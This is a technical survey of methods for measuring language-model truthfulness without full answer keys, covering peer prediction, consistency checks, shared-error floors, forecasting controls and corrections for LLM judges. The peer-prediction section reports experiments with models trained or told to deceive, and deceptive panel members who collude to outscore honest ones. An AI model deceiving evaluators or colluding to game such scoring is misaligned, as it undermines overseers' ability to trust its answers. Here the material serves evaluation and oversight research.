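Economists have studied the related problem of how to reward people for honest answers when nobody can check them. One method, peer prediction, scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what others will answer. The idea is that an honest answer from someone who looked at the facts gives useful clues about what other observers saw, while a made-up answer doesn't.

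Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted this to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, which the paper calls an expert although it can be small and weak, then estimates how probable each answer is. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take one participant's answer as the source and another's as the target.
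2. Have the expert estimate the probability of the target answer without seeing the source.
3. Show the expert the source and have it estimate the probability again.
4. Add the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first to the source's score.
5. Repeat for every pairing of source and target, and for every expert if there are several.

If the source raises the probability of the target from 10% to 40%, it earns log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, it loses about 0.69. The calculation uses no reference answers, and the resulting scores rank the participants without estimating how often each one is right.

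Qiu and colleagues' honesty theorem applies when all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are likely to be related. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect a higher score by being the only one to deviate. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Different models don't start with identical beliefs, so a second theorem assumes instead that the participants' and experts' beliefs are random draws from one population. Honesty is then still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts.

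The experiments used 37,079 questions in 85 subject areas. In one experiment, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

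Another experiment compared the scores of two copies of the same model, one instructed to be honest and the other to deceive. Depending on the pairing of expert and participant, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, where chance would give 50%. Small experts often did well against larger participants. For example, a 360-million-parameter expert picked the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model 80% of the time. Ordinary judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

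Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. Whether a witness is honest or lying matters little to a juror who can work out the case alone, but it matters more to one who has to rely on the witnesses.

### Whether a shared misconception would score well

The honesty theorem is about participants who report what they believe, and it doesn't require those beliefs to be true. If every model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is each model's honest answer, and it also helps predict the others' answers.

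The scoring rule can give a misconception a higher score than the truth. Suppose five models are asked for the capital of Australia, and four answer Sydney while one answers Canberra. The expert initially gives each city a probability of 50%. After seeing one model's answer, it assigns an 80% probability to any other model giving the same answer. Each model that answered Sydney then scores about 0.12 on average across the other four models, because three of them also answered Sydney. The model that answered Canberra scores about −0.92, because the other four all answered Sydney.

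This problem might be avoidable, but only if an answer contains a clue about the other answers and the expert uses it. For example, an informed model might write that Australia's capital is Canberra although many people think it is Sydney, which could help the expert predict the other answers. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point when they say that someone who gets a hard problem right can often guess where others will go wrong.

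The results on factual questions are not encouraging. Across all subjects, the correlation between average peer prediction score and average accuracy was 0.50. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. The paper doesn't establish why, but widely shared misconceptions would have this effect.

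Peer prediction was also no better than a good judge at telling whether an individual answer was correct. Its correlation with correctness was at best 0.19, with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, and fell to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Correlations tend to be low when one of the two variables has only two values, here right and wrong, so the comparison between methods matters more than the size of the numbers.

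The main limitation Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, not several who collude. They tested panels of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter expert making the predictions, a single deceiver scored below the honest members, but deceivers scored higher when they made up half the panel or more. With a much smaller expert, honest members still scored higher when the panel was evenly split, and results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

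Models that share a misconception have the same effect as colluders, even without communicating, because they all give the same false answer. They are also harder to deal with, because each one is already answering honestly, so the theorem offers no reason for it to change its answer.

Another scheme, *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), assumes that the models' reports are independent given the truth because the models run separately. But models that run separately can still make the same errors.

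### The surprisingly popular rule

A majority can be wrong while a minority knows both the right answer and the mistake that most others will make. The surprisingly popular rule, which dates from 2017, is meant to find such minorities. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule then picks the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted.

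Denisov-Blanch and colleagues explain the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to say yes. The other 20% know the capital is Harrisburg and say no, but they expect 80% to say yes because Philadelphia is more famous. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%. Only 80% said yes, so yes is less popular than predicted, and the rule correctly picks no.

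The rule needs that informed minority. If 97% of models give a false answer and on average predict that 90% will give it, the false answer is surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the rule on five open models, asking each what percentage of language models would answer yes. On the 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where they report an accuracy of 5.7%, the reversed rule, which picks the answer that was less popular than predicted, was right 80% of the time, or on about 28 questions. The rule itself was right on about seven.

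The five models' single answers were right between 10% and 28% of the time on average, so the 5.7% is probably the score of their pooled vote. Reversing that vote would have given five more right answers than the reversed rule did, so this result is not a success for the rule. A tester also can't know to make either reversal without reference answers.

On the other sets of questions, the reversed rule did no better than guessing. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied the original rule to each model's own repeated answers on 100 general factual questions, its accuracy was within about two points of a majority vote's. The models predicted other models' votes well, but those predictions did not consistently indicate which answer was true.

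## Tests that expose shared errors without reference answers

Unlabelled answers can sometimes prove that two agreeing models are both wrong, though they can't show that the models are right. A model that accepts both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" has made at least one mistake, whatever the numbers are. If a second model also accepts both, the two models share an error. Testers can also look for agreement on questions that no model could have the information to answer, or ask about future events and wait for the outcome.

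### Contradictions in one model's answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a general method for finding errors by checking for contradictions. The tester picks questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation, even if nobody knows the answers. If the model's answers break that relation, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a football team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup. If a model gives a team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, the tester can tell before the tournament starts that the model has made a mistake.

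Fluri and colleagues checked forecasts from two OpenAI models against four such rules. The table gives the share of strong violations, those above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A violation of the first rule is strong when the two chances add up to more than 120% or less than 80%.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
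| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the chance | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A running total, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, never falls | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are long out of date, but a follow-up experiment still suggests that a model can get better at one check without becoming more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase rule and Bayes' rule did not fall.

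The test also works when no person could check the answers. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, plays far better than any human. When a position has no pawns, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a model can be consistently wrong.

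### The consistency floor for two models

In November 2026, Gorbett and colleagues extended the test to two models. The tester writes pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, and each model judges every claim separately. The two models share an error on a pair if both accept the false claim. Without labels, the tester sees only which claims each model accepted.

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | Shared error? |
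|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Certainly |
| Both claims | One claim | Only if that claim is false |
| One claim | The same claim | Only if that claim is false |
| One claim | The other claim | No, but one model is wrong |
| Neither claim | Anything | No |

The consistency floor is the share of pairs in the first row, where both models accept both claims. In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of shared error is therefore 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip, and it can't be distinguished from a correct answer without knowing which claim is true.

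The floor is the highest minimum rate of shared error that a tester can guarantee from the answers alone. In the second and third rows, the models' answers would look the same whichever claim was false, so every claim the models jointly accepted in those rows could be true. The rate of shared error would then equal the floor, and any higher minimum would be wrong.

If all those claims are false instead, the rate equals the share of pairs with at least one jointly accepted claim. Suppose this share is 90% in the example. The answers then show only that the rate of shared error is between 6% and 90%. Among the pairs where the models jointly accept at least one claim, they jointly accept a false one in at least 6 of 90, or 6.7%. The true figure is 10 of 90, or 11.1%.

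When both models reject both claims in a pair, they have also certainly made an error, because they have both rejected the true claim. The floor excludes these pairs because it measures only false claims that both models accept.

### What the floor found in real models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The team calculated the floor for every dataset except TruthfulQA, because its answers aren't logical opposites and pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one would have required the labels.

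Many of the models tended to say yes, which made them accept both claims of a pair more often and so raised the floor. To correct for this, the team also trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal states. The team then raised the threshold for a "yes" until each model accepted as many claims in its text answers as its classifier did.

With this correction, on three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false. The certified floor, computed without labels, was between 2% and 11%. These three datasets mostly test reading, such as whether a film review is positive or whether one text follows from another. On the fourth, which has short statements about cities, translations and numbers, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false. The 37% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often models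 agree on false facts about the world.

The next table shows how much of the shared error the floor detected, and how much of it came from both models flipping the same pair.

| Dataset | Caught, before correction | Caught, after correction | Both flipped, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual statements | 98% | 78% | 1% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 74% | 33% | 29% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 71% | 30% | 27% |
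| Film reviews | 85% | 45% | 17% |

In the remaining cases, one model flipped the pair and the other accepted both claims. Before the correction, part of the floor's apparent success came from the models' tendency to say yes. The floor also detects less shared error when models are more consistent. If developers trained two models never to contradict themselves, the floor could drop from 6% to zero while the rate of shared error stayed at 10%. A falling floor is therefore not evidence that models share fewer errors, although a high floor does prove that they share some.

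The guarantee also depends on the claims in each pair contradicting each other. "Marie Curie was Polish" and "Marie Curie was French" seem contradictory, but she was born in Warsaw and later became a French citizen. Two models that accept both claims are right, but a tester who treated the claims as contradictory would record a shared error. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but a tester with new material would have to write them.

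The study also tried using Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on shared error. On film reviews, the measured rate of shared error in the models' text answers exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models, because the method counts shared errors as correct answers.

The floor doesn't identify which of the other agreed claims are false. To find likely candidates, the team ranked claims that two classifiers both accepted by how close the less confident classifier had come to rejecting them. In the top tenth of the ranking, 23.2% of the claims were shared errors, compared with 10.2% in a random selection. The ranking requires no labels beyond those used to train the classifiers.

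### Models from different families

Testers often pair models from different families, hoping they will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues checked this with labels, using the classifiers' verdicts instead of the models' text. The average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both classifiers in a pair accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of classifier, this share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

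A lower correlation reduces only the extra overlap between two models' errors, not the overlap expected by chance. The team repeated the comparison without two of the five families, because each had only one model and those models were less accurate than average. With the first type of classifier, the extra overlap fell from 4.9% of false claims within families to 3.8% across them, while the chance overlap rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%. Choosing a model from another family therefore reduced the extra overlap, which was only about half of the shared error, by about a fifth.

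Individual pairs differed far more, with shared error rates from 0.5% to 29%. A tester who needs a second model to check the first will learn more by measuring how often that pair shares errors than by looking at who made them.

Accuracy also mattered more than independence when the team compared the classifiers with the models' own text. The rate of shared error on false claims was 13.3% for the text, after correction for the models' tendency to say yes, and 9.1% for the classifiers. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as the text's, so nearly all of the improvement came from their higher accuracy.

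### Questions that no model can answer

If models agree on a question that has no true answer, knowledge can't explain their agreement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore gave models random strings and had them choose one of four letters after each. The highest kappa was 0.35. If the models use all four letters equally often, this means they made the same choice on about 51% of strings, compared with 25% by chance. The same pairs of models tended to agree at temperatures of 0 and 1, so adding randomness to the answers didn't remove the shared bias.

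A test for shared errors can use questions that resemble real ones but ask about made-up concepts. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write such multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, from physics to religion, and mark one of the four options as correct. Other models then answered without seeing which option was marked. On the questions they answered, they picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The figure rose to 86% when the question-writing model first wrote a paragraph about the concept and based the question on it, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph. Two models that each pick the marked option 86% of the time must agree on at least 72% of questions.

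The wording of the options gave some clues. In questions based on a paragraph, the marked option was usually the longest. But always choosing the longest option would not have scored 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they guessed the answers to 340 questions themselves. Models from before ChatGPT could not guess the answers well either. The newer models seem to share conventions about what a correct option looks like, which is different from sharing a false belief about physics.

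That agreement depended on having four options to choose from. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked open questions about 62,411 invented names, made by recombining parts of real ones. They kept a name only if it appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any substantive answer about such a name is wrong, so the test needs no reference answers. The table shows how often models answered instead of abstaining when the name was an invented technical term.

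| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

Models often went along with a question that assumed the term existed, even though they seldom accepted the term when asked about it directly. The check for existence isn't perfect. A web search flagged 4.6% of the names as real, but excluding them didn't change the findings.

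Jung and Gonen measured how often models invent an answer, but not whether the invented answers match. In one of their examples the answers differ, which makes it a co-failure but not a shared error. Asked where the fictional "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B chose North Tarrytown, New York, while Mistral 7B described a collision at Los Angeles airport.

Different models seldom invent the same academic paper. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and looked up their 69,557 citations in three databases. Only 16.5% of the titles given by a single model matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. Agreement between models was therefore strong evidence that a paper existed.

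The true contrast is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. Naser counted a citation as real only if it closely matched a database record, and more than half of the rejected citations were near matches. In a sample of 75 near matches, 71 were real papers. A slightly garbled title is unlikely to appear in another model's list, so many of the titles that only one model gave were probably misquoted titles of real papers. Models also tend to cite famous papers, so the test is less informative about obscure ones.

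Invented answers match more often when a strong pattern limits the possibilities, as with the invented code modules in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*. A tester therefore can't assume that two open answers weren't invented just because they match.

### What these controls prove

Controls of this kind prove that models can agree without knowing anything about the subject, and they can also show how much agreement to expect when models guess. Suppose two models both know the answers to the same 70 of 100 four-option questions and guess on the other 30. If their guesses were unrelated, they would agree on an average of 77.5 questions. If their guesses matched 51% of the time, as they could on the random strings, they would agree on about 85, and the increase would come entirely from shared habits of guessing.

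The controls don't show that agreement on real questions is equally uninformative. A model that has learned the answer doesn't need to guess, and one that does guess may do so differently when the options are meaningful. Jung and Gonen found that a model's rate of abstaining on invented names correlated at 0.78 with its rate on rare real names, compared with 0.31 for common ones. Invented names may therefore indicate how a model behaves when it knows little about a subject, but this result concerns abstention, and nobody has shown the same for shared errors.

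A tester could repeat the control, comparing two models' choices after random strings, each time new versions of the models come out. If the choices matched more often than before, the models would have become more alike in some way unrelated to accuracy. This would be a reason to look for new shared errors on real questions, but it would not show that any exist.

### Questions whose answers arrive later

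Some questions have no answer when the models are trained but will have one soon. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues collected 100 yes-or-no questions about events that happened after five open models finished training. Each prompt contained only the question, with no recent news. Single answers were right between 49% and 53% of the time, depending on the model, and a majority vote over each model's own answers scored between 45% and 54%. Pooling all five models' votes didn't help under any voting rule. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so all of these results are consistent with random guessing.

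Even so, the models' answers tended to agree. The models had no access to the outcomes, so this agreement must have come from similar assumptions about what usually happens. Voting combines whatever information the voters have, and these models had almost none about the events in question, so the result doesn't show that combining forecasts is useless.

Newer studies gave models more information. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) used 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public by July 2025. All the outcomes came after the models' training data ended. The team gave each model information available at the time of the forecast, asked for a probability, and averaged the probabilities from different models. On the scoring scale, a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points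 and perfect foresight earns 100.

The best combination of five forecasts used two from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best possible score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 was only third best on its own. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. These differences are small, and the team chose the best of 101 combinations after seeing the outcomes, so the ranking of the models' contributions is more informative than the exact gains.

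Unlike voting, averaging models' probabilities guarantees a squared error no larger than the models' average squared error. The error of the averaged forecast equals that average minus a measure of how far apart the models' forecasts are. Suppose one model gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The combined forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625, which is lower than that average but still higher than the better model's error.

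Other forecasting studies also give mixed results:

- Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), Douven found that formulas trained to combine the forecasts beat every individual model. Training such a formula requires questions with known outcomes.
- In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models ranked business ventures before anyone knew how they would turn out. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Combining all 20 models, or just the top three, did worse than that. One pair of strong models reached 0.77, but the gain could have been due to chance.

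The timing of the questions matters as much as how the forecasts are combined. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models about 568 Metaculus questions that had been settled between 2019 and 2025, some before the models' training ended. On 27.1% of the questions, all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%. Spiro flagged these as probable leaks, where the outcome was likely in the training data. Excluding them raised the best model's average squared error from 0.161 to 0.212. That increase overstates the effect of leakage, because the filter also removes questions that were easy even without it.

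Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors, and it was about the same without the flagged questions. A correlation this high can arise without shared false beliefs if the models can't foresee the outcomes. For example, if two models give every event a chance of about 50%, both will be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated.

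Waiting for the outcome avoids leakage because no training text can contain the result of an event that hasn't happened. The tester also doesn't need a reference answer written by another model. This protection is temporary, since later models may be trained on reports of the outcome. A tester comparing two versions of a model needs questions that were settled after both were trained. Even then, the newer version may forecast better only because its training data includes more recent news. If the models can search the web, the tester also has to block pages published after the forecast date.

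Asking models questions whose answers will be published later works for elections, product launches and sports results, but a forecast isn't quite a statement of fact. A model that gives an event a 30% chance hasn't made a mistake if the event happens. Questions about official statistics that have been compiled but not yet published are closer to ordinary factual questions, because the answer is fixed when the model responds. Most questions people ask have no such release date. To check whether a model knows the date of an old battle or the right dose of a common drug, a tester has to look up the answer.

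## Measuring a claimed accuracy gain with a small set of checked answers

Looking up answers takes time and money, so a tester comparing a new system with an old one has to decide which answers to check. Some commercial systems combine several models, such as Perplexity's Model Council, which according to Thomson Reuters sends every query to Claude, GPT and Gemini and has a fourth model combine their answers. Suppose the maker of such a system reports that its answers match a panel of other models on 88% of questions, up from 80% for the previous version, or that a model judge now finds fewer hallucinations. The new version may be more accurate, or it may share more of the panel's or the judge's errors.

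A model's agreement with another model's answers can even fall as its accuracy rises. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider yes-or-no questions where one model's answers serve as the answer key. If the other models are right wherever that model is right, and on some other questions too, each of their extra right answers counts as a mistake. The scores then rank the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

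### Checking the questions on which two systems differ

An evaluator can measure a gain with the fewest checks by giving both systems the same questions and checking only those they answer differently, since the others can't affect the gap in accuracy.

In a hypothetical test, the two systems answer 1,000 factual questions, each with one right answer. They give the same answer to 850 and different answers to the other 150. Checkers look up the correct answers to those 150, and the tester compares the results with the panel's consensus.

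| Result of the check | Questions | Panel matches the new system | Panel matches the old system | Panel matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new system is right | 50 | 48 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the old system is right | 45 | 20 | 24 | 1 |
| Neither is right | 55 | 42 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 150 | 110 | 30 | 10 |

The new system gained 50 right answers and lost 45, so its accuracy rose by 0.5 points. Its agreement with the panel rose by 80 questions, or 8 points. Among the 150 questions, the new system matched the panel on 48 right answers and 62 wrong ones, and the old system matched it on 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Shared errors therefore account for 56 of the 80 extra matches.

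If 150 checks are too many, the tester can check a random subset and scale up the result. Choosing the subset based on the panel's answers would bias the comparison. For example, on the 110 questions where the panel matches the new system, that system leads by 48 right answers to 20, so a tester who checked only those questions would estimate the gain at 2.8 points.

The 1,000 questions are themselves only a sample of those the tester could have asked. Let b be the number on which only the new system is right, c the number on which only the old one is right, and n the total. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

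√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the standard error is 0.97 points, so the margin of error is 1.9 points either way. On similar questions, the new system could be anywhere from 1.4 points worse to 2.4 points better. To rule out chance, the 95 questions that only one system got right would have to split at least as unevenly as about 58 to 37.

Using the same questions for both systems also makes the result more precise. If each system had answered a different set of 1,000 questions with about 80% accuracy, the margin of error would have been 3.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends keeping each question's two results paired when calculating the margin, because treating them as unrelated loses the added precision.

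Some of the 150 differences may come from chance variation. A tester can estimate how many by running the old system twice on the same questions. If the two runs differ on 100 questions, the update probably didn't cause most of the differences between the versions.

### Auditing the answers on which everyone agrees

The 150 checks don't cover the other 850 questions, so the tester can't use them alone to estimate either system's accuracy. The tester also needs a random audit sample of the matching answers. Suppose checkers look up 100 of the 850 and find 88 right. Then about 748 of the 850 are right, which puts accuracy at about 79.8% for the new system and 79.3% for the old one. If the checkers had found only 60 right, the figures would have been about 56.0% and 55.5%, still 0.5 points apart.

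With 100 checks, the margin is about 5 points on either system's accuracy but 1.9 points on the gap between them. A tester can therefore estimate how much better one system is more precisely than how accurate either one is.

Unanimous answers from a panel need the same kind of audit, because when every judge makes the same error, no disagreement reveals it. An audit can also show what kind of errors the judges share. On the sentence pairs that all nine of his judges got wrong, Kohli found that 51% of the mistakes were false verdicts of contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the pairs. A tester who saw this pattern would know to distrust unanimous verdicts of contradiction.

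A tester who checks n randomly chosen unanimous answers and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate among unanimous answers is below roughly 3/n. If a share r of them is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 3% after 100 checks without an error, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. Finding one error raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

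Detecting a small change in the rate of a rare error takes many checks. If the rate of shared errors among unanimous answers fell from 1% to 0.5%, a tester would need to check about 4,700 of these answers from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement. Few audits are that large, so testers can usually confirm that shared errors have become rarer only if the drop is large or they use questions where such errors are common.

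Auditing only the unanimous answers also gives a minimum for overall accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that if a panel unanimously accepts 60% of a system's claims and at least 90% of those are true, at least 54% of all the claims are true. This holds no matter how the panel members' errors are related.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts

A judge can grade thousands of answers for little money, but the share it accepts differs from the share that is true. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the two ways in which a claim can win acceptance. Let θ be the true share, w the share the judge accepts, se its sensitivity and sp its specificity. The judge accepts a fraction se of the true claims and 1 − sp of the false ones, so

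w = θ × se + (1 − θ) × (1 − sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (w + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

This formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978 and was first used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge in the earlier example (w = 0.80, se = 0.95, sp = 0.70), it again gives about 77%. Among 1,000 claims, the judge accepts 731 of the 769 true ones and 69 of the 231 false ones, or 800 in total.

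*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the raw acceptance rate is too high for inaccurate systems and too low for accurate ones. For this judge, the dividing line is an accuracy of about 86%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the raw rate also understates real gains. Here, a 10-point gain in accuracy would raise it by only 6.5 points.

The corrected figure has a wider margin than the raw one, because the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity too. With n claims graded by the judge, and m₁ true and m₀ false claims among those that people checked, the variance is approximately

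[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

If the judge grades 1,000 claims and people check a separate random 200, finding about 154 true and 46 false, the estimate that uses the judge has a margin of error of about 7 points. Counting the true claims among the 200 would give a margin of about 6 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared seven LLM judges with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. For every judge, estimating directly from the human labels would have given a more precise result than using them to correct the judge. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to be worthwhile. The paper's formula implies that correcting a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worthwhile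 only if both are at least 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are right.

### Why each system needs its own correction

Reusing the old system's sensitivity and specificity for the new one saves money, but it can make shared errors look like a gain in accuracy. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 84% of the new version's claims, up from 80%, although accuracy could have stayed at 77%. With the old figures, the formula gives 0.54/0.65, or 83%. If accuracy did not change, the correction has increased a false gain from 4 points to 6. If the judge's specificity on the new version is 53%, the formula gives 77% again.

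Fiedler found the same problem in real data. Two judges graded the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to MMLU-Pro questions, which have known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
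| Corrected, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful.

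Youden's J, defined as se + sp − 1, helps explain these results. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts true and false answers equally often. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the other figures.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between the two values. A large difference suggests that the systems should not share a correction, but a small one does not show that sharing it is safe. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that chance could explain, yet the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

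Researchers sometimes apply one correction very widely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. The researchers estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 labelled pairs, then used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs. The paper lists as a limitation its assumption that both rates are constant across all these pairs. The specificity estimate is based on just 94 pairs, with three false matches, so the true rate of false matches could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

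### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses the checked answers only to learn about the judge, although they are also direct evidence of the system's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference uses them for both purposes:

1. Have the judge grade a large number of the system's answers.
2. Draw a separate random sample of answers from the same system, and have both the judge and human checkers grade it.
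3. In that sample, subtract the judge's acceptance rate from the true accuracy. The result estimates the judge's bias on this system.
4. Add that difference to the judge's acceptance rate on the large set.

Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. In a sample of 200, it accepts 162, or 81%, while the checkers find 156 right, or 78%. The judge's rate is 3 points too high in the sample, so subtracting 3 points from 80% gives an estimated accuracy of 77%.

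The variance of this estimate is the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by 200. The first term is tiny, and the second is smaller when the judge and the checkers disagree less often. If they disagree on 22 of the 200 answers, the margin of error is 4.6 points, compared with 5.7 points for the 200 checks alone. Without the judge, a 4.6-point margin would take about 300 checks.

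A refinement weights the judge's verdicts by how useful they are. The tester starts from the accuracy in the checked sample and adds λ times the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the large set and in the sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the method above, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In this example the best weight is about 0.7, so the estimate is 78% + 0.7 × (80% − 81%), or 77.3%. The margin falls to 4.3 points, about the same as from 350 direct checks. If the judge is useless, the best weight is near zero, and the estimate is almost as precise as one from the checked sample alone.

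On Fiedler's data, this version did better than the correction formula. It estimated the difference in mathematics at −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside the interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this poor, researchers should weaken the claim, whatever method they use.

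The checked answers have to come from the system under test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of right answers differs between the checked set and the large set. The correction formula avoids this bias as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. A tester therefore can't assume that either method will work with labels from an earlier model.

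### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels a judge could save under the best possible method of this kind. The answer depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, each checked answer is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary checks. They prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it grades.

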